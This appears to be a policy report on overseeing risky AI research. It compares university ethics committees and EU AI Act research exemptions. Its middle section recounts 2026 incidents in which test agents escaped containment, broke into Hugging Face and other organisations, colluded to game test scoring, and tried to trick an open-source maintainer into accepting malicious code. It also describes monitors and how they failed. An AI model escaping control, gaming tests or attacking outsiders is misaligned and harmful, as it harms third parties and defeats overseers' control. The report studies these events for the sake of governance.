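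A low caseload could mean that dangerous research is rare or that committees don't hear about it. The Joint Committee considers research of concern a rare exception in universities. Some evidence also supports the second explanation. Contact persons estimated their own KEF's visibility at less than 50% on average, and a quarter put it below 30%. Siegmund told Dreyer that responsibility lies with the lead researcher and that many lead researchers probably do not know this.

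### Advice with some force behind it

A KEF gives advice, and the researcher usually decides whether to follow it. German researchers have a constitutional right to academic freedom, which makes it legally awkward to give KEFs a general power to block research. Under the Joint Committee's model statutes, members of an institution "should" consult the KEF before starting a project with significant security risks.

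Higher-education laws in eight of the 16 German states call on universities to handle security-relevant research responsibly, and four of these laws explicitly require research ethics committees to play a part. German funders also use funding as leverage, but less consistently than Stanford does. An applicant to the DFG who sees a direct risk of serious misuse must explain how the benefits compare with the risks and how to reduce those risks. If the university's own rules require a KEF opinion, the applicant should attach it. In funding calls for international projects in the bioeconomy and quantum technology, the federal research ministry has required applicants to consult their KEF if they have one.

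At Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large research centre, researchers must consult the KEF about security-relevant projects, and departments such as the one that handles outside funding check that they do. The KEF advised against an energy project with a foreign military partner because the centre is committed to peaceful research and the terms for publishing the results were unclear. The executive board makes the final decision on such projects, but Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert do not report what it decided.

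### How the German committees treat AI

The Joint Committee's definition covers every discipline, so AI research needs no separate category. Research is "security-relevant" if someone could misuse the resulting knowledge, products or technologies to cause harm. Such research is "of concern" if the misuse could be direct and the harm significant.

The word "direct" makes the definition so strict that, according to Siegmund, not much is left. This keeps the committees from having to review much of the university's research, but it is hard to apply to AI. The toxic-molecule search by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals produced a list of candidates that somebody would still have had to make and test. A committee that reads the definition strictly might decide that misuse would be indirect and clear the project, while another might focus on how much work the list would save a poisoner. Some members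 of the Joint Committee have used this case in a simulated consultation to test their guiding questions.

Several of the questions suit AI research well: whether the dangerous result is new or already available from published work, whether outsiders would have the skills and equipment to misuse it, and whether the committee should review the project again later. The last is especially useful for a model whose abilities become clear only after training.

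Committees have had little practice with such cases so far. In 2022 and 2023, 11 KEFs reported advising on at least 30 projects. The contact persons gave the field for only half of these, of which seven were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science. Some AI projects may have been counted under other fields. The University of Lübeck's committee, for instance, advised on a system that analyses images from helicopters to find people in distress, which could also help someone hunt them. The joint Bavarian committee began with health and care projects but now receives more on automated driving and AI.

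The committees' strongest objections have concerned partners more than technology. Military links were the reason for both of the wholly negative opinions issued in 2022 and 2023. One KEF regarded an energy project as arms cooperation, and another objected to Chinese partners known to work with China's military. These concerns are legitimate, but they differ from the question of what a model could do, whoever used it. The committees might give more attention to a harmless model built with a military-linked partner than to a dangerous one built by a single German laboratory.

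Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert doubt that KEFs are equipped to judge foreign political systems, and suggest that the committees refer such cases to specialists. Germany is setting up a National Platform for Research Security, with a service office at the Science Council, which advises the federal and state governments (Wissenschaftsrat 2026). If the platform takes over questions about foreign partners, the committees may have more time to assess the research itself.

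### Refusal, outside money and company partners

The Stanford scheme relies on control of a grant, while the German one relies mostly on professional duty. This difference matters most when a researcher does not want to cooperate.

At Stanford, a researcher who refuses to change a project can lose the grant if the institute follows the panel's advice, but keeps their job and can look for money elsewhere. The panel supported every proposal in the trial, so nobody knows whether the institute would turn down a project it had already chosen on merit. In Germany, a researcher can usually go ahead despite a committee's negative opinion, unless the institution's management intervenes or a funder objects.

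*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain et al., 2026) argues that review without the power to refuse can make matters worse, because people treat the paperwork as proof that they have acted responsibly. It calls for university committees that can veto the transfer or use of research, but not the research itself or its publication. Committees could use the veto only against dangers defined in advance, such as a credible prospect of military use, and researchers could appeal. Funders could write similar conditions into grants.

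They support the argument with a simple model of how responsibility weakens as more people share it. If *n* is the number of actors in a chain and α is the chance that each further actor coordinates with the others, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α^(n−1)/n. With their default values of six actors and α = 0.95, the share is about 13%. The model assumes that a veto raises it to 100%, so the calculation illustrates the problem of divided responsibility but doesn't show that a veto would solve it. A real committee might give in to pressure from the university or hesitate to use its veto. The proposal also mainly concerns military use, and a veto over transfer would come too late if a researcher had already published a model's weights.

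Stanford's panel sees only applications to funders that have joined the scheme, so it does not cover researchers with outside funding. The German duty applies to researchers whoever funds the project. In principle this is a large advantage, since outside money supports much academic research. In practice, most German committees depend on researchers to recognise a risk and ask for advice, which was also a weakness of the American rules on dual-use research of concern. Stanford's panel avoids this problem within its narrow scope, because every applicant must submit a statement and the panel reads the statement of everyone the institute wants to fund. Jülich comes closest to combining the two approaches, because its duty covers outside funding and an office checks whether researchers have met it.

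A researcher who works with a company can make commitments only for the university's part of the project. Stanford's applicants have to consider what a company might do with their work, but the company doesn't have to sign anything. German committees examine partners more closely. One KEF partly advised against a project on simulation software because its corporate partners had close ties to the military. In a biology project, another objected to the party that had commissioned the work and set conditions on confidentiality and publication. A university can write such conditions into a research contract and refuse to sign without them.

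If the university withdraws, the company can continue with its own staff or find another university. Universities also have no agreed way to settle disagreements between their panels, whereas federally funded studies of people that involve several American institutions must generally rely on a single institutional review board.

### The case for university review

The best argument for university review is that it can change a project's details while they are still easy to change. When Stanford's panel asked whether an AI tutoring system would replace teachers, the developers committed to designing it for classrooms with a teacher present. German committees attached conditions to at least 11 of the projects they considered in 2022 and 2023. For some biology projects, they asked to see risky results before publication or recommended stricter laboratory precautions than the state authority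 had required. An official in a distant agency would be less likely to know which of these changes were practical.

Conferences also review ethics, but only after the research is finished. In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026).

Universities also employ a wide range of experts. Stanford's panel included members from nine departments, among them computer science, medicine, philosophy and political science. The University of Mannheim's ethics committee adds two members with relevant expertise when a case raises security concerns. Few companies could assemble such a range of experts from their own staff, although neither university's arrangement guarantees a specialist in biological weapons or hacking.

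Another argument for committees is that they protect academic freedom. Governments may be tempted to use security rules against research that is merely inconvenient, and a committee of fellow researchers is less likely to do so. Siegmund describes the KEFs as a protection for researchers, who can ask for advice when they see a danger. The DFG and the Leopoldina add that laws can control research only to a limited extent, because methods change and nobody can reliably predict how others will apply the results. Both organisations have an interest in avoiding regulation, but the difficulty they describe is real. Committees face it too, although they can change their questions faster than a parliament can change a law.

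### The case against it

University review of AI has the same conflict of interest as the life-sciences system, and reviewers may work with a project's researchers for decades. At Stanford, panel members wrote their first comments anonymously to avoid damaging relations with colleagues. One of the scheme's designers, a dean, did not analyse the trial data because she supervised some of the researchers and panellists. A shared committee like the Bavarian one might be more independent of any single university. KEF members discussed this possibility at a meeting in Munich in 2024, but there seems to be no evidence on whether shared committees reach different decisions.

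The quality of review also varies. Many KEF members review projects alongside their teaching and research, usually with little administrative help, and committees lose expertise when their members change. At least 30 institutions use checklists or guiding questions, but some of these concentrate on laboratory safety and others on military links, so the same AI project could pass at one university and raise concerns at another. Having a committee is not enough in itself. In a survey of language-technology researchers by Kaffee and colleagues, most respondents had access to an ethics board, but only a minority were satisfied with their institution's help in preventing misuse.

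More staff and training could improve university review, but they would not give universities authority over the companies that build nearly all the leading general-purpose models. University review therefore makes most sense for biological AI models, many of which come from academic laboratories, and for academic research on security flaws, such as the Linux study. It can also cover a professor's part in a company project, but reviewers would not learn from it what the company is training or how its staff use the model.

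A company could set up a similar panel. Since 2013, Microsoft Research has had an ethics review programme that considers effects on communities and societies as well as on the people studied, and it was one of the models for Stanford's scheme. Company researchers do not depend on grants, so Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie the review to the allocation of interns or permanent posts instead.

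## Three laboratories whose test agents reached outside systems in July 2026

Frontier developers already review their own research, but three disclosures showed in unusual detail how internal review can fail. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, each announced that AI agents taking hacking tests had acted against real people or organisations.

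OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models reached the internet from a partner's test environment and broke into the systems of three organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents at the institute took unauthorised action on the live internet, including trying to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code.

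The laboratories ran these tests to learn how well their models could hack, so that they could decide what safeguards the public versions needed. They learn most when the usual filters are switched off, but running a model that is good at hacking without those filters is dangerous.

### How OpenAI reviewed its models beforehand

OpenAI had a formal structure for safety decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses what frontier models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. It also oversees the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who make the decisions. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety and security practices.

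On paper, the board committee is fairly independent. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, notes that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission in safety decisions, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee oversees both the development and deployment of models, and it "supposedly" can halt a release. However, a committee can oversee a company's practices without approving each experiment.

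Many of the safeguards were tied to release. OpenAI tested a model's capabilities before offering it to the public. The version it gave customers had filters against dangerous requests, instructions to stay within bounds and, in some products, a second model to check risky actions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applied its risk assessments to models deployed externally. It covered internal deployment only in some cases, for the risk that a model might evade oversight.

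Research relied more on containment. Agents ran in separate environments with restricted network access, and security staff watched for unusual activity. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had used them mainly where staff were coding with models, and less in training and testing.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, dated 20 July 2026, describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had not caught, and the company paused access. OpenAI could therefore restrict a model that no customer had used, but in this case it did so after staff had seen the failures.

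### Who approved the tests, and who noticed

The table compares the three cases. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, appears in all of them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who approved the test** | Not named; OpenAI calls the testing routine | Not named; the tests ran in an environment belonging to a partner, Irregular | Not named; the set-up was standard practice at AISI |
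| **When the agents acted** | 8 to 13 July, with the break-in at Hugging Face from 11 July | From April | 25 to 28 July |
| **Who noticed** | Hugging Face, then OpenAI after a separate alert on 19 July | Anthropic, in a search of past test runs on 23 and 24 July | AISI's security team, on 28 July |
| **Who heard, and when** | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Irregular and the three organisations from 27 July, the public on 30 July | GitHub before publication, the public on 4 August |
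| **Who investigated** | OpenAI, with the security company CrowdStrike; METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour | Anthropic and Irregular; METR review planned | AISI, with a separate analysis by Anthropic; METR review planned |

None of the three accounts names a person or committee that approved the test. Somebody may have approved it internally, but the public cannot tell whether anyone considered the risk to outsiders first. Attestations like those in the July 2026 life-sciences policy would at least have left a signed record.

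AISI comes closest to describing a decision. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. A standing permission like this can stay in place after the reasons for it no longer hold. The German committees' question about reviewing a project again later might have helped here.

### The warnings at OpenAI

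OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack on Hugging Face. Its technical report gives this sequence:

- **Around 26 May:** an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software service, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were misusing the same service. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
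- **5 July:** after the service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and repaired it, and told its supplier about the flaw the next day.
- **7 July:** hacking tests resumed. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and had broken into Hugging Face by 11 July.

When the tests restarted, the incident response leaders had not understood how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner. Security teams see many alerts, and stopping every test after each alert would make research very slow. But on 5 July the responders had evidence of a serious compromise, and the company still restarted the tests within two days.

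The problem was partly about who had authority to act. OpenAI's plan for preventing a repeat includes clarifying who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, and which kinds of behaviour staff must report to more senior people. This suggests that the rules in force in June left too much to the judgement of whoever was on duty.

Release review would not have solved this. The main model was an internal research prototype that only a few staff used and OpenAI never intended to release, so it would never have reached a release review. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, also took part in the attack, but in a test version with weaker safeguards than the released one.

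Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, when the two companies compared evidence. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests and, by 25 July, had halted all training and use of the main model.

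Other AI executives soon demanded a fuller explanation, according to Fortune (2026). On 24 July OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board committee, but gave no date. The report appeared about a month later.

### The terms for outside investigators

OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

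- **Time:** the team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for two days.
- **Period:** OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July.
- **Questions:** the parties agreed on seven, covering matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for one of these, on whether the design of the test had contributed.
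- **Exclusions:** the team would not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies or how the behaviour had arisen in training.
- **Publication:** METR could describe the general terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information.
- **Payment:** METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

None of the seven questions covered who had approved the test or why staff had let it continue on 27 June. The warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure fell outside the agreed dates. METR could therefore establish much of what the agents did, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of its staff's actions.

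The investigation was still useful. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI emphasised that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat it. When METR pointed out gaps in its data, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied more, which raised the number of records of individual agents from about 285 to about 1,300.

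One critic blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. If companies would not agree to that, a law could require it after serious incidents.

METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent and says that, apart from the cases it flagged, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. But it also acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. METR says these concerns influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its findings. Better terms in a single contract would not remove that pressure, because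 the company would still choose whether to invite investigators.

### What Anthropic's search found

Anthropic started looking for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. On 23 July it began searching 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking tests the same day. The search found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the incidents.

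The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the test environment was connected, and neither company realised this for up to three months. To catch this, whoever approved the tests would have needed to check the connection as well as read the plan. The case also shows how easily partners can lose track of who is responsible, which is a weakness of joint research projects too. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

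Anthropic had already spent months improving its security. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. But that effort had left out evaluations, especially those in outside environments. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. A small sample would probably have missed six runs out of 141,006.

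Anthropic also changed its diagnosis in the August post. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intended. In August, it added two alignment problems: the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. By then it was also considering AISI's incident, which involved an Anthropic model. The revision suggests that readers should be cautious about a company's first account of its own incident, even when the company has been open about it.

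### When the government runs the experiment

AISI, which has no product to sell and exists to find dangerous behaviour before the public encounters it, ran a dangerous experiment itself in July. It tested seven models in 122 runs, with open internet access and the developers' filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

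Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) said the models had gone "rogue". AISI's explanation was more mixed. The agents pursued their goal in ways nobody had asked for, but in some runs faulty instructions made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. AISI had also given them internet access without telling them not to use it against real people.

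AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security team seeing the unusual traffic on 28 July, much faster than OpenAI's response. But the agents' unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier, and general security monitoring found it only afterwards. OpenAI had already announced its own incident when the activity began. AISI may have thought that incident less relevant because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment, whereas AISI's already had permission to go online.

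The maintainer of the open-source project rejected the malicious code. The episode resembles the University of Minnesota's Linux study, except that an agent devised the deception. In both cases, the people exposed to the risk had no say beforehand.

AISI does not appear to have needed outside approval for its test. Its own staff found, investigated and reported the problem. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), another British government body, supported the later security work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This brought in outside expertise but did not necessarily give the NCSC the power to refuse a test. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, although in August the two were still working out its scope.

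Anthropic provided a different kind of check by carrying out its own analysis of how its model had behaved, as AISI (2026) noted in its October follow-up. Since the incidents, Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow practices such as blocking internet access by default and monitoring tests as they run. As worded, the request would apply to AISI when it does such tests.

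These practices are sensible, but they leave the government tester partly answerable to a company whose models it assesses. AISI needs developers to grant access and switch off filters, and a developer with less honest motives could use safety conditions to delay an unwelcome test. A public body outside AISI would be a better judge of AISI's most dangerous experiments if it had enough technical expertise. It would be the structurally separate overseer that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) considers part of effective oversight.

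### What the laboratories changed

In August, **OpenAI** paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It did so because of the July incident and because its upcoming model, Astra, might receive a "Critical" cyber rating. On 20 September, another internal research model escaped a restricted training environment, and OpenAI paused training again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's emergency stop had failed.

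The company also changed who must respond to warnings, and how quickly. Under the plan in its technical report, monitors that read models' reasoning and actions should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. Staff are on call around the clock for the most severe alerts. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work, whereas the 27 June test continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

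In late September, OpenAI proposed safety documents for frontier training runs. These may fall short of full safety cases, which the company finds harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had moved frontier training offline and used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found more ways out, which OpenAI addressed as it resumed training.

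OpenAI's November policy adds a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a research job to stop, which should end the model's output within 35 seconds.

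The review before staff use closes a gap, but it might not have prevented the July incident, because the main model was still in research. At that stage, the new system relies on containment, monitoring and whatever safety documents the company requires before training.

**Anthropic** paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It also stopped some of the riskier kinds of training for several weeks. It then introduced a monitor that can block an escape attempt, end the task and alert a person. It has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees', according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

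In the same essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident caused the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

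Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help develop its successors. The wait gives staff time to find problems before they rely on the model for research, but it does not by itself make testing during that period safer.

**AISI** paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised three changes before restarting them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each test, and a reassessment of how it designs tests. On 1 October AISI said it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in hacking tests. AISI also said it had improved how it makes decisions about risk during testing.

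### Whether these changes are enough

Supporters of internal review can point out that the changes directly address what went wrong. The laboratories now monitor more tests as they run and are less willing to let agents online. OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. An outside committee could hardly have responded that quickly. It might have demanded better containment beforehand, but only someone with access to OpenAI's systems could have stopped the agents.

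The companies have also made real sacrifices. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Anthropic's three incidents might never have become known without its voluntary search.

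The clearest evidence on the other side is the escape on 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced stronger safeguards. It shows that a company can sincerely but wrongly believe it has dealt with a problem. OpenAI has since gone further by taking frontier training offline, so the escape does not show that the current system will fail.

Better monitoring also depends on people acting on alerts. On 27 June OpenAI's alert worked, but staff let the test continue. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI's new rule on pausing reduces this risk by making staff justify continuing, but people under pressure to finish a test may still be too quick to dismiss an alert as false.

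No outside investigator has publicly judged whether OpenAI's remedies are adequate. METR's terms excluded them, and OpenAI says its established safety governance (the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee) reviewed them. OpenAI's estimate that the new monitoring would have caught the attack is useful, but the company made it after studying exactly what the agents had done, and a new kind of attack could be harder to recognise.

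The companies can also rearrange or abandon their own controls. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among other teams. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its specialists reported to the head of safety. The new arrangement may work just as well, but OpenAI did not need outside approval to make the change.

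Beyond voluntary steps, Amodei wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and to limit how quickly AI can improve itself and how fast frontier development moves. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, presents the essay as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, a view Mowshowitz calls the "operational excellence" theory of alignment.

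Embedded evaluators could meet some of these objections because they would see tests in progress, rather than waiting to be invited in after an incident. To let them stop a test, a company would also have to give them a veto or a way to take an urgent warning to a body that could overrule its managers. This power could be limited to the most dangerous tests, such as those that run a highly capable model without its usual safeguards, so that ordinary research would not have to wait for outside approval.

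## Laws on company research before release: the European Union, California and Congress

After the July incidents, OpenAI chose which outsiders could investigate and limited what they could examine. A law could take that choice away from a developer. But AI laws tend to regulate products, and the main model in the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The European Union (EU) has a broad AI law with a disputed exemption for research. California requires confidential reports on the risks of internal use, while Congress has passed no comparable law.

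### The AI Act's two research exemptions

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system combines a model with the software that lets people use it or lets it act. The main rules on models apply to general-purpose ones, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission explains that providers of the most advanced models must notify it when they know they are developing one. They must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

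Article 2 keeps some research outside the Act through two exemptions:

- **Article 2(6)** depends on purpose. It exempts a model or system that somebody has "specifically developed and put into service" for scientific research and development alone. It covers the use of the model as well as its creation.
- **Article 2(8)** depends on timing. It exempts research, testing and development before the provider places the model or system on the market or puts it into service. Work on a commercial product qualifies, but testing in real-world conditions does not.

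The Act does not define "scientific" research. Recital 25, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles, contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) looks for a dividing line in the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, whereas product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, while finding ways to use AI chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

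Pistillo accepts that the analogy has limits. Physicists at CERN do pure science on an enormous scale, so size alone cannot determine whether work counts as scientific research. Purpose is also hard to establish, because a company can build a scientific finding into its next model. Under the EU's data-protection law, scientific research is a much broader category that includes technological development and privately funded work, and a company could cite that law in its defence.

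If a university team trained a protein model for its own scientific work, Article 2(6) would exempt both the training and the team's use of the model. If a company had commissioned the model for a product, science would no longer be the only purpose, and the team would have to rely on Article 2(8), which stops applying once somebody puts the model into service. Publishing the model would probably end the scientific exemption too, since a public release is unlikely to serve research alone. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, warn academics that the Act's obligations can apply to them and that the paperwork could hinder science.

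Even after publication, a protein model would probably be too specialised to count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act, so the duties on systemic risk would not apply. The Act therefore does little about open biological models, whether or not a research exemption covers them.

Article 2(6) would not help a company with an unreleased general-purpose model, because companies normally build such models for products. Article 2(8) would exempt training and contained testing. But if the company plans to release the model, it cannot ignore risk until then. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which most of the relevant providers have signed, requires signatories to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. A company's duties are much less clear for a model that it never releases, even if that model is more capable than anything on sale.

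| Case | Article 2(6), science only | Article 2(8), before market or use | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university trains a model and uses it only for science | Applies | Applies until the team puts the model into service | Outside the Act |
| The university publishes the model | Doubtful | No longer applies | Possibly inside, but without the general-purpose duties if the model is specialised |
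| A company trains and tests a future product in a closed environment | Does not apply | Applies | Mostly outside, though the code of practice covers risks during development |
| Company staff use an unreleased model for product work | Does not apply | Disputed | Inside, on Pistillo's reading |
| A company's test agent escapes and acts on outside systems | Does not apply if the model is meant for products | Disputed | Unsettled |

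### Whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market

The AI Act does not expressly mention a company's internal use of its own models. Pistillo argues that the Act covers much of it anyway, in four steps:

1. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system "into service", and its definition of that phrase includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union.
2. Staff at a frontier developer rarely use a bare model. The company builds it into a system that has access to code, tools and computing power.
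3. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, should be treated as having placed the model on the market.
4. A general-purpose model that staff use in this way therefore comes under the Act, even if no customer ever sees it.

The first step is harder to apply to American companies, because they can keep a model on American servers. Pistillo answers that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. The Act could therefore apply if an American company's staff in the EU used results from its research agent. On this argument, however, a dangerous experiment might fall outside the Act because nobody in the EU used the results.

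Recital 97 also lifts the obligations on models used for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could describe a hacking test as such a process. But such tests may be essential to a product, since companies use them to decide what safeguards it needs, and an agent that breaks into another organisation's systems may well affect somebody's rights. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model creates a further difficulty by excluding models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

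Pistillo wrote before the July incidents, and his argument is stronger for everyday use by staff than for a test. Engineers who use an unreleased model to write the company's code have put it into use. But Article 2(8) exempts testing, which includes running a model in a closed environment to measure its hacking ability.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the OpenAI incident, may be an easier case for regulators because it was already available to customers. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the test took place before the model reached the market. It could reply that it had tested a separate version with weaker safeguards. A court would then have to decide whether removing a model's safeguards makes it a research project again. Treating it as one would be odd in a law about risk, because removing safeguards makes a model more dangerous.

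### The dispute after the summer's incidents

The Commission has not committed to either reading. In September, it told the legal news service MLex (2026) that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wanted the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it reads the exemption. He said the Act would need updating if the exemption covered models that break out of a test. He argued that the risk begins when the technology becomes available, which can be well before a company releases it to the public. The EU had adopted amendments to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July, so a further change would mean reopening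 a law it had only just revised.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry and a member of Ireland's AI advisory council, thinks the Act is plainly inadequate for frontier models, especially on cybersecurity. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, replied that nobody can read the Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

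Uuk's position fits the purpose of the exemption. Lawmakers can reasonably exempt research that harms nobody outside the laboratory, and the exclusion of real-world testing suggests that they intended this limit. But "testing in real-world conditions" normally describes something a company does deliberately, whereas OpenAI thought its agents were isolated and Anthropic thought Claude had no internet access. If the exemption ends only when an agent escapes, a regulator can act after the escape but may have no power to require better containment beforehand.

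A clear rule covering all internal testing would also have drawbacks. It would discourage some of the tests that reveal what a model can do, and small developers might test less. The Commission could limit this by covering only the most capable models and the most dangerous tests, such as those that switch off a model's safeguards. Case-by-case assessment lets the Commission set such limits later, but until then companies have to guess whether their testing is covered.

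### What the Commission has done so far

Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them. Two days later, the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The obligations had applied since August 2025, so the companies already had duties in July.

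By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, its first regulatory step under the new powers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, was looking into the two companies' incidents. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

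The Commission had not announced a formal investigation by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission brings a case on that basis, the companies will probably rely on Article 2(8), and the EU's courts may have to decide how far its exemption goes.

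### Whether the AI Office can restrict a model

Scannell told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models on the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. The Commission, however, includes restriction in its own list of powers. The official texts of four articles largely settle the disagreement:

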